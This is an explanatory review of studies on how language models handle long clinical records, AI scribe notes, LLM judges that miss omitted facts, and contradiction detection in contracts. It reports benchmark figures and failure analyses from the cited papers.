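*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval with using the full record to answer questions about real hospital notes, using open models based on Qwen2.5. Retrieval did better overall. The researchers also sorted 185 questions, each with more than 8,000 tokens of notes, by type. For questions about topics such as a patient's mental state or discharge instructions, retrieval gave the better answer in 61.7% of cases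 and the full record in 27.7%. For questions about changes over time, the full record did better, by 53.7% to 36.6%.

The second result is 22 questions against 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a smaller set of difficult cases that the researchers sorted by hand, answers to 7 of 10 questions about changes over time were more reliable with the full record. Neither sample is convincing alone, but both are consistent with the antibiotic dates and the near tie on MedLoCoMo's questions across stays. AlMannaa and colleagues suggest that retrieval breaks up the sequence of events. For example, the model may receive a passage recording that a patient was taking a drug on Tuesday but not the note that ended the treatment on Friday, because that note ranked too low.

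### Questions the record cannot answer

In Akinrele and colleagues' test, 286 of the 1,000 questions assumed something that the patient's history did not support. An invented example is "Why did the doctors stop the patient's insulin during the third stay?" when the doctors never stopped it. The right response is to reject the premise or decline to answer. On average, the four models did so for 14.8% of these questions when given the full history and for 28.7% to 33.5% with the other four methods.

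GLM-4 declined 42.7% of the unsupported questions across stays when it received only recent stays, but 6.3% when it received the full history. This doesn't establish that models are more careful when given less, because some of the refusals were probably correct only by luck. MedLoCoMo builds these questions around near misses, which are stays that resemble what the question describes. A model given only the latest stays often receives neither the near miss nor anything else on the subject, so it declines and gets credit without having checked the rest of the history.

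Some models declined unsupported questions much more often. In the original benchmark, GPT-5.1 declined 90.2% of them and the open model Qwen3.5-27B declined 92.3%, while two medical models, MediPhi and Lingshu-32B, declined none. But a model that declines most unsupported questions can still do poorly on answerable ones. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered only 31.3% of the answerable questions across stays, compared with 44.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which declined just 38.8% of the unsupported ones. The larger model may have scored lower because it also declined questions it could have answered.

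### Medication reviews in the NHS

A medication review requires the full record, because the reviewer has to decide whether anything in it calls for a change to the patient's drugs. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, on the records of 277 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. Many were chosen because they had known prescribing risks. The records contained coded entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but no free text. For each patient, the system listed safety issues and proposed what to do, and one experienced clinician assessed its output.

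The clinician found that 206 patients had an issue that required action and 71 did not. The system flagged all 206 (100% sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 59 of the other 71 (83.1% specificity). However, a patient counts as detected if the system reports any issue. The system identified all the issues correctly in 121 of the 206 patients, and in 71 of those 121 it also proposed the right intervention. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, the system was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%). For 28 patients, everything it reported was right but it missed at least one other issue, which the 100% sensitivity doesn't reflect.

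Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures, from 148 patients, into five patterns.

| Failure pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too confidently when the situation is uncertain | 51 | A patient was taking methotrexate and a painkiller that interacts with it. The system advised withholding methotrexate without consulting a specialist, although this could cause a serious illness to relapse. |
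| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | A frail woman of 80 with heart and kidney disease had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier. The system advised restarting all of them. |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | A woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of ramipril. The system treated the second as a mistaken duplicate, but no single tablet provides the intended 3.75 mg. |
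| Getting facts wrong | 25 | The system stated that Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | A woman of 76 with cognitive impairment was taking amitriptyline, which can worsen such problems. The system advised stopping it at once instead of reducing the dose gradually. |

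In this scheme, only the 25 factual errors (14%) count as missing or false knowledge. The other 153 are failures to apply knowledge to the situation. Normand and colleagues report that the system recognised relevant safety concerns in every patient who had an issue. They conclude that giving models more medical knowledge, through retrieval or medical training, would not fix most of the failures.

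The ratio depends on how the cases are classified. Normand and colleagues attribute the misunderstandings of everyday care to missing knowledge about British prescribing, and if all 30 counted as knowledge failures, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1. But the system's instructions stated that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, so in the ramipril case the model had the relevant information and didn't use it.

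Some of the failures may also come from the set-up. The instructions required specific actions and did not allow a specialist referral on its own, which may have encouraged overconfidence. The system also had no free text, so it lacked information about what a frail patient wanted from treatment. A doctor's note explaining why the 80-year-old woman had stopped her heart drugs could have changed the advice. But the clinician worked from the same coded data and evidently drew different conclusions, so the missing notes can't explain all of the failures.

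The headline figures are probably too favourable, because the clinician saw the system's output while judging each patient. The researchers estimated the effect by running the system ten more times. It flagged the patients it had originally flagged in 96.4% of the repeat runs, but patients it had not originally flagged stayed unflagged in only 62.9%. From these rates, the researchers calculated that a fresh run would match the clinician's verdict on whether there was an issue for about 87.8% of patients. The observed agreement was 95.7%, and they attribute the 7.9-point difference to the output's influence on the clinician.

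If someone had followed the advice without further review, 48.3% of the failures were rated as causing no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, advice to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm. The system did worse on more complex patients, averaging 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for patients on at most four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. The model tested was from August 2025, had one attempt per patient, and could not look anything up or ask questions.

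### ChatEHR at Stanford

Evaluations like these don't cover daily use, where doctors choose the questions. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat system inside Stanford's electronic health record. Stanford made it available to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. In roughly the first three months, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. ChatEHR can process records of up to 20 million tokens by splitting them into chunks that the model reads in parallel.

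Users select the period and the types of data that the model receives, so a user in a hurry can create the first kind of recency bias by choosing a short period. Stanford anticipates this by instructing the model to explain, when the answer is missing, that the information may lie outside the selected period. Access to older and outside records can be valuable. In one case, after almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify a tumour, ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution that led the pathologists to a definite answer.

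Summaries were the most common request. Shah and colleagues checked 719 of them and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries contained at most one unsupported claim. In an earlier pilot, the typical errors were events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and actions attributed to the wrong person.

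Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, checked each piece of a summary against up to 200 short excerpts that a search had selected from the record, so it could wrongly reject a true claim if the search missed the supporting entry. It looked only for unsupported claims, so a summary that left out a severe allergy would have counted as free of errors if all its claims were supported. User feedback is a limited safeguard because only about 5% of users gave any, and a doctor who hasn't read the chart can't easily notice what a summary lacks.

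## Clinical notes with facts missing, and AI judges that pass them

An AI scribe turns a conversation between a clinician and a patient into a draft clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to correct before signing. If the scribe leaves out an allergy and the clinician doesn't notice, the note still looks complete, and later readers have no reason to look for the missing fact. This is a silent omission, meaning that an important fact is missing and nothing in the text shows it.

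The usual automatic safeguard is an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the output with its source and flags problems. Stanford's judge for ChatEHR looked only for unsupported claims. Other judges are also instructed to look for missing facts, but in tests they mostly failed to find them.

### A census of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them dating from August 2026. The consultations were 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American appointments and 40 scripts the team wrote. Of all the notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified failure. The scribes had no access to patient records, and they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's own system might have supplied. Excluding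 those errors, the rate is 24.8%.

The largest group of failures involved allergies and medication. In one consultation the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note included a prescription and no allergy status. Another note listed half the correct dose of paracetamol. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis, and one of its notes included the advice for gastroenteritis without naming the condition. Two scribes documented physical examinations for telephone consultations.

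To find the failures, Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for a particular kind of error, and one looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 candidates and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each read the full transcript and note, with instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. Where they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. The 618 candidates that survived amounted to about 265 distinct errors, because several searches often found the same one.

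Clinicians checked small samples of the result. A physician on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 verified failures, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12. These figures are less reassuring because the researchers had mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of those too. The samples can't show whether the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

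### Why published error rates differ

Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in earlier audits of scribes, but 23.1% in the census. The products differ, and so do the reviewers' standards. To measure how much the standard matters, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 notes under a lenient instruction. It was told to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note enters the record.

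| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on one instruction. Using GPT-5.5 alone would also have roughly doubled the share of notes with an error. Neither figure in the range is the true rate. When a hospital compares two vendors' published error rates, the difference may come from different review standards.

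A strict standard also changes the mix of errors that reviewers accept. They can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but they must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Reviewers told to reject doubtful cases will reject many omissions. The models accepted 32.2% of the candidates for wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of those from the search for missing facts. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Counting by note instead of by error removes most of the disagreement with one earlier study. Physicians in that study reported omissions in 18% of their own AI-drafted notes, and the census found them in 15.4% of notes.

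Each note in this research is based on the transcript of a single conversation, which is far shorter than a hospital chart. A judge can read the whole transcript and note at once, so truncation and failed searches can't explain what it misses. The census's error rates don't apply to summaries of charts, where a system has to choose from hundreds of notes and may never read some of them. Missing facts are also hard to notice in a fluent summary of a chart, and probably harder than in these notes, because many more facts could be missing.

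### Deleted lines and inserted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler version of the judge's task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, and the average input had only 5,000 tokens. The score, F1, combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

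Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 71.2%, when allowed to reason before answering. It scored 95.4% on numbers, 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on code. The project's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, also lists that average as the top score. The paper's models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Three of the models also did the reverse task, in which lines were inserted instead of deleted. They scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. With deletions, the same models scored between 30.2% and 73.5% on poems and between 29.0% and 35.7% on code. Some of the gap may be because the inserted lines came from the Harry Potter books and are easy to recognise in a poem or a program.

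Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is responsible, because a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no tokens to attend to. To test this, they wrote "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, and the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. Two weaker models gained even more. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker shows where each gap is, which would help any reader, however its attention works.

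The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for clinical notes, where the gap may be a single fact. Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% on average and often produced several times as much text as the document contained. An ordinary program that compares two files line by line would solve the whole benchmark instantly, so an organisation that has both versions of a document should use one. Line-by-line comparison doesn't work for a scribe's note, which rewords the conversation and properly leaves much of it out.

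### Building notes with a known gap

Testing whether judges catch omissions requires notes that are known to be missing a particular fact. Researchers usually use clinicians' notes as the answer key and count anything in them that a scribe's note lacks as an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to the census, checked 98 of these reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts. All 98 differed from their transcript in at least one way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some notes also stated a guess as a certainty. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

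A language model did this audit under strict rules, and one collection's notes are short by design, so the 100% figure may overstate how flawed the clinicians' notes are. They are still a poor answer key, because a scribe can leave out an allergy and lose no points if the reference note lacks it too.

Fox and colleagues therefore built their key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note and supplied a quotation for each fact. Three further checks were for unsupported facts, facts too trivial to require, and anything that could not have come from the transcript. The team already had its own handwritten lists for 27 consultations, and the method recovered 646 of the 650 facts on them. It also produced many more facts than the handwritten lists contained, so the researchers kept only those whose absence would make a competent clinician consider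 the note deficient.

Models then corrected each reference note to match its fact sheet, although 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check. Finally, they made copies that each contained a single error. This produced 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and the same note without the error. The main test uses 495 pairs, of which 293 have a fact removed and 202 have something added or altered.

### What a score of 0.5 means

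With twins, a tester can ask whether the judge prefers the better note. The measure is called paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

One judge gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of the omission pairs and the same score in 63%. Counting each tie as half, its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585. A perfect judge gets 1. A judge that guesses at random or gives every note the same score gets 0.5 on average, so 0.5 means the scores contain no information about which note has the error.

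The judge was GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, answering without reasoning first. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, which varied in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supports the note or also that nothing important is missing, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they used one answer or combined eight. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

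Four of these eight designs were not told to look for omissions, so it would be unfair to conclude from their failure that they can't detect them. The other four reached 0.54 to 0.63, which is hardly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same gap in the two designs that the researchers repeated with it, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

In daily use, a judge has to assess each note without a clean version to compare it with. Its performance then depends on its detection rate, the share of flawed notes it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean notes it flags. The design with the best paired discrimination flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be chance. A yes-or-no design flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but it would also have sent 32.1% of the clean notes back to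 the clinician. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in one design, detecting about 20% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate between 0.9% and 3.6%, so performance on single notes clearly depends on the model.

Human reviewers also miss omissions, but in one experiment physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

### Remedies that did little

Fox and colleagues tried to improve the judge in several ways while still asking it about the note as a whole.

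| Change | Effect on paired discrimination for omissions |
|---|---|
| Asking about missing facts as well as unsupported ones | +0.04 to +0.08 |
| Asking for a score instead of yes or no | +0.04 to +0.07 |
| Combining eight answers instead of taking one | +0.01 to +0.05 |
| Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions to a judge already in commercial use | +0.05 |
| Letting a program rewrite the prompt automatically | about 0 on unseen consultations |
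| Letting the judge reason before it answers | +0.01 to +0.12, depending on the prompt |

The commercial judge is the team's own product, and its prompt originally contained the sentence "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that sentence didn't improve detection, which was 13.1% without it. Replacing it with an instruction to report important omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of the clean notes.

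Tuning a prompt on a small sample can produce gains that don't carry over to new cases. The automatic rewriting program tests prompts and uses descriptions of their errors to write new versions. In one attempt, the winning prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 consultations not used in the tuning.

Reasoning raised the judge's scores on missing facts more than most of the other changes did, but it also raised the scores on added and altered content, so the gap remained. The researchers' explanation resembles the one for deleted lines. The judge can search the transcript for an invented dose because the dose appears in the note, but it has no particular item to search for when asked whether anything is missing.

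### Listing the facts and checking each one

The methods that worked replace this open question with many small ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
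3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. Another model takes a second look at the absent ones.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

This pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean notes. It detected 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. Each flag includes the missing fact, so the clinician knows what to check.

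The other method came out of the automatic rewriting. One prompt the program generated, without being given the idea, had the judge list the important facts and then check the note for each. The prompt did poorly at first because the judge had no room to reason through these steps. Once the judge could reason, it gave nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. By majority vote over three runs, this detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and 58.9% of those with a critical one, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Each of the three runs costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

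A further experiment separated the effect of the list from that of the individual checks. On a subset of the pairs, a judge that gave the whole note one score reached 0.57. It reached 0.63 when its prompt included the pipeline's list of facts but it still gave one score. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from the separate verdicts.

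Detection also depends on how a system combines the verdicts. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and flawed ones 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the share of facts a note contains. With the false-alarm rate at 2.1%, a threshold on this share detected 7.6% of the omissions in the subset. Flagging a note if any critical fact was absent detected 20.6% using the same verdicts.

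Even these methods leave most omissions undetected. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 notes have an important omission. At the rates above, the pipeline would flag 37 of those 150, along with 23 notes that have no important omission. Of the 940 notes it passed, 113 would still have one, or 12%, compared with 15% before the check. With the other method, the figure would be about 11%. A clinician who read the unflagged notes less carefully as a result could easily miss more omissions than the check catches.

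### How far to trust these results

The pipeline and the benchmark were both built by listing facts from the transcript, so the pipeline may succeed because both use the same criteria for which facts matter. Fox and colleagues respond that the pipeline did about as well on the same pairs with a different set of prompts and the judge model itself extracting the facts. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which system gave which verdict, and the physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But the physician co-wrote the paper, and the company behind the study sells evaluation tools. No outside clinician has yet confirmed that a note is deficient without the removed facts.

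The detection rates also changed when the researchers tested the methods on real scribe output. They used 87 census notes with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error.

| Method, at its original threshold | Flagged, verified omission | Flagged, no verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Inventory prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Many of the flags in the last column may be correct, because the census used a strict standard and the 174 notes are probably not complete. Each flawed note in the benchmark has one planted error, whereas the pipeline found an average of two facts missing from each real note. A hospital using either method would have to set the threshold on its own notes. The researchers did this for the inventory prompt, which then flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others, but they did not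 reset the pipeline's threshold. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it named the same missing fact as the census about three times out of four, based on an approximate comparison of the wording.

The pipeline will also tend to miss invented symptoms, because it only checks whether the listed facts are in the note, and adding a symptom doesn't remove any of them. An organisation that uses the pipeline needs another judge for unsupported claims. The inventory prompt, which told the judge to check for both missing facts and unsupported claims, did not have this problem.

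### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed on one kind of omission, where a fact is missing from its own section but appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose a scribe leaves the allergy section empty, but the treatment plan mentions that the doctor chose a different antibiotic because of a penicillin allergy. A check for the allergy finds it in the plan and marks it as present, but a nurse or a program that reads only the allergy section would miss it.

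The benchmark's main test has 57 such pairs, in which the main statement of a fact is missing but a full restatement remains. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes. The inventory prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes. Switching the pipeline's judge to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised paired discrimination on these cases to 0.64, but the rule for flagging notes still caught none.

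It is debatable whether a judge should flag these notes, since the information is still there. In 37 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full collection, the surviving statement was in the assessment or plan, where a person reading the whole note would find it. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the removed statement, so a reader who goes straight to the relevant section would miss it. If someone will read the whole note, passing it seems right to me only in the sense that little is lost, but passing a note that feeds an allergy list is a serious failure.

 

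Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, which would reveal a fact in the wrong place, but they have not tested this.

The corrected notes stated 32% of their facts more than once, which made the benchmark hard to build. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 71 passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

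### Flags on claims that the chart supports

Judges can also reject true claims. This happened in a trial of Scout, Duke's system for searching patient charts, which Gao, Balu and colleagues describe in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. GPT-4.1, an older model, split Scout's answers into individual claims and compared each with the patient's chart. It reported 51 errors across 70 answers. The researchers then checked by hand all 187 claims in the answers for five patients. GPT-4.1 had correctly accepted 170 of them and flagged the other 17. The chart supported 11 of the flagged claims, two more were true but lacked a proper citation, and four were real errors.

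In several cases the judge missed evidence in the chart that Scout had cited correctly. In others it marked a fair paraphrase as a mistake, or flagged an answer for leaving out something irrelevant to the question. The real errors included outdated information that a more recent entry contradicted.

The length of the source probably contributes to these false alarms. To reject a claim as unsupported, the judge has to check that nothing in the chart supports it, which is manageable with the transcript of one consultation but much harder with years of notes. Five patients are too few to estimate how often judges make this mistake, but a hospital that accepted all 51 reported errors would probably have overestimated Scout's error rate.

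The judge's count also doesn't measure what Scout left out. The trial relied on senior physicians who knew the patients to assess that. They scored the finished work without knowing whether staff had used Scout, and rated completeness 0.84 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale when staff had used it than when staff had searched the chart on their own.

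## Contracts and reports that contradict themselves

Two contradictory statements are both in the document, whereas an allergy that an AI scribe omits leaves no trace in the note. But each statement can look correct on its own, so a reader notices the contradiction only by comparing them. In a long contract, they may be 40 pages apart.

### What counts as a contradiction

Two factual statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. Contracts and policies consist mostly of rules, which need a slightly different test. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines two clauses as contradictory if some situation is covered by both and no single course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for professors therefore doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee falls under both.

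The table uses an invented contract between a hospital and a company that stores its data.

| Type | Clauses | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Clause 6: "The supplier shall keep all data for seven years after termination." Clause 14: "The supplier shall delete all data within three years of termination." | From the fourth year on, the supplier breaks one clause or the other. |
| Superseded entry | Clause 6, and a later signed amendment: "The period in clause 6 is now two years." | Only one period applies at any given time. |
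| Exception | Clause 6, and clause 7: "Clause 6 does not cover payment data, which the supplier shall delete after 90 days." | Clause 7 removes some data from the scope of clause 6, so the supplier can obey both. |
| Ambiguity | "The supplier shall keep all data for a reasonable period." | A single clause has several possible meanings. |

A reader who sees only the two sentences often can't tell these cases apart. The reader needs the amendment's date to recognise it, as with revised figures in accounts, and needs the words that limit clause 6 to recognise the exception.

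Some researchers apply the definition more loosely than others. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) treats two documents as contradictory because one promises certain reports by 30 March and the other by 15 April. A company that submits the reports on 30 March complies with both, so a system that strictly followed Sami and colleagues' definition would not flag the pair and would lose points. The different deadlines still matter, because a report sent on 10 April would be late under one document and on time under the other.

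### Why the task grows faster than the document

Each of n statements can conflict with any of the n − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives

number of pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

A contract with 2,000 statements therefore has 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs, and one with 4,000 statements has almost 8 million. If a system checks every pair of the 2,000 statements and wrongly flags one consistent pair in a thousand, it raises about 2,000 false flags. If the contract contains ten real contradictions and the system finds them all, only about one flag in 200 is right. Reducing the false flags to ten would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 200,000.

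Some conflicts appear only when three or more statements are read together. Suppose one clause requires delivery within ten days of an order, another forbids work from starting in the first seven days, and a third requires five days of testing once work has started. Any two of these are compatible, but no supplier can obey all three. Checking every group of three among 2,000 statements would take about 1.3 billion comparisons.

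The usual shortcut is to compare only statements with similar meanings. Sami and colleagues applied it to 100 personnel policies from a local government, which contained 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs. They paired each clause with only the 25 most similar to it, which left about 31,000 pairs, or 2%. At one false alarm per thousand pairs, that would mean 31 false flags instead of about 1,500. The real number is higher, because the remaining pairs concern the same subjects and are easier to mistake for contradictions. GPT-5 mini screened the pairs with instructions to keep doubtful ones, and only 9% to 36% of its flags were correct, depending on the document collection.

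The filter misses contradictions between passages that don't resemble each other. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchases. In a leave policy, it may contradict a clause that gives approval of leave to the personnel office, but the sentence doesn't contain the word "leave". Sami and colleagues had a language model add a sentence to each clause explaining what the clause does and to whom it applies. This raised the share of known contradictions that survived the filter from 74% to 98%. Mantravadi and colleagues' filter keeps only five candidates per sentence and drops bullet points, numbers and sentences of fewer than ten words, so it could easily miss a conflict between a clause and a price list.

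In a final step, Sami and colleagues had a model reread each flagged pair with the five clauses before and after each half. This reduced false flags from 29 to 5 in one comparison, since exceptions often appear next to the rule they limit. The complete system reached F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.92 on three collections. In matched comparisons, a model given the whole text at once scored at most 0.34. The paper also reports gains of 23 to 51 points, so the gap must have been smaller in some other comparisons.

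In two of the three collections, the researchers had written the conflicting clauses themselves. They also looked for existing contradictions, and confirmed three in a university's regulations and two in 750 pages of American defence personnel rules. Nobody knows how many others those documents contain, so these five can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

### Flaws planted in real contracts

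*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than 7,500 altered American contracts. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote passages to create flaws, and another Gemini model discarded the weak ones. Three language-technology researchers then accepted 98.6% of the flaws they checked. A legal expert confirmed that the categories of flaw were realistic, but no lawyers reviewed the individual flaws.

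An in-text flaw conflicts with another part of the contract, so a model can find it by comparing two passages. In one example, the original definition of "content" included music and video. The altered version covers only text and images, although a later section still grants the right to perform the content publicly. A legal flaw conflicts with the law, so finding it requires legal knowledge. For example, the parties originally agreed to act in good faith, but the altered version says they will "attempt" to do so, which falls short of the duty in California's commercial code.

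The benchmark also contains ambiguities, omissions, inconsistent terms and structural flaws, many of which are not strictly contradictions. The table therefore shows results only for in-text inconsistencies in commercial contracts, except in the last column, which averages all types of flaw. The rates for original contracts are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Original contracts flagged | Planted flaws located | Flags matching no planted flaw | Accuracy of explanations (0–5) |
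|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 83% | 27% | 76% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 74% | 41% | 54% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 95% | 45% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% | 38% | 76% | 2.4 |

The first two columns come from a yes-or-no question about whether a contract contains any discrepancy. Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first on this task, with F1 scores of around 63% on commercial contracts. But about half of the contracts were altered, so a program that always answered yes would score 67%. Three of the models flagged original contracts more often than altered ones. Real flaws in the originals can't explain this, because the altered copies contain them too. Something else in the set-up must have influenced the answers, and these scores are weak evidence of how well the models detect contradictions.

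The location results are more informative, although the paper contradicts itself about them. The main text says that showing the models a worked example reduced missed flaws and increased false flags. The detailed results mostly show the opposite, so the labels for the two rates may be swapped. Either way, the table shows that every model missed more than half of the inconsistencies, and that more than half of its flags matched no planted flaw.

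The models' explanations for commercial contracts averaged 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.8 to 2.5 for completeness, as scored by GPT-4o. The models had more trouble with conflicts between the contracts and outside law. They located between 19% and 41% of these conflicts, and none named the right law in more than 14% of cases. A system that can look up statutes would probably do better. All four models were small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

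### Within one document or between two

Mantravadi and colleagues created 50 documents for a fictional aerospace company. A language model chose an important sentence, wrote a statement that directly contradicted it, and worked it into the same document or a different one. People who rated the documents noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases.

The researchers compared three detectors: a small classifier trained to label sentence pairs, GPT-4o, and a combination that uses the answer from whichever of the two is more confident. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published results.

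| Detector | Found, same document | False alarms, same document | Found, two documents | False alarms, two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 82% | 84% | 67% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 16% | 88% | 38% |
| Combination | 89% | 6% | 76% | 8% |

Mantravadi and colleagues conclude that contradictions between documents are substantially harder to detect than those within one document, partly because the combination's precision fell from 89.5% to 66.1%. Most of that fall occurred because real contradictions were rarer in the between-document test, where they made up 51 of 306 pairs, compared with 38 of 100 in the same-document test. With the same share in both tests, precision between documents would have been about 86%. The combination did find a smaller share of the real contradictions between documents (39 of 51, compared with 34 of 38 within a document), but with so few cases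 the difference could be chance. GPT-4o alone found more of the contradictions between documents than the combination did, but also raised many more false alarms.

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) report the reverse in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*. In their tests, every model did best on contradictions between two documents, and models generally did worst on those within one document. So a contradiction's difficulty doesn't seem to depend simply on whether it crosses a document boundary. Most models also did better when the conflicting statements were important, which suggests that they are more likely to miss conflicts over minor details.

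These tests can also overstate performance, because the detectors receive ready-made pairs. When GPT-4o had to judge whole documents, it flagged 79% of those with a planted self-contradiction but also 30% of the clean ones, according to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026).

### Bringing distant clauses together

A system can also help a lawyer compare clauses and leave the decision to the lawyer. *CONTRAVIS* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) links paragraphs of a contract that refer to each other or have similar meanings. GPT-4.1 uses these links to propose possible contradictions, and the lawyer views the passages side by side and accepts or rejects each proposal.

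The researchers planted five contradictions in each of four contracts and ran GPT-4.1 on them with and without the links. In the contracts of 15 and 31 pages, it found 8 of the 10 contradictions with the links and 6 without them. In the contracts of 47 and 55 pages, it found 7 of 10 with the links and 2 without them. Even the longest contract fits easily in GPT-4.1's context window, so truncation can't explain the misses. The links also increased false flags from 6 to 13 across the four contracts, but precision hardly changed, at 54% with the links and 57% without them.

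However, the comparison favours the use of links. To create the contradictions, the researchers started from the paragraphs with the most links and gave GPT-4.1 the paragraphs connected to them, so the planted conflicts are where the system searches best. Real drafting errors may well occur between paragraphs that neither cite nor resemble each other.

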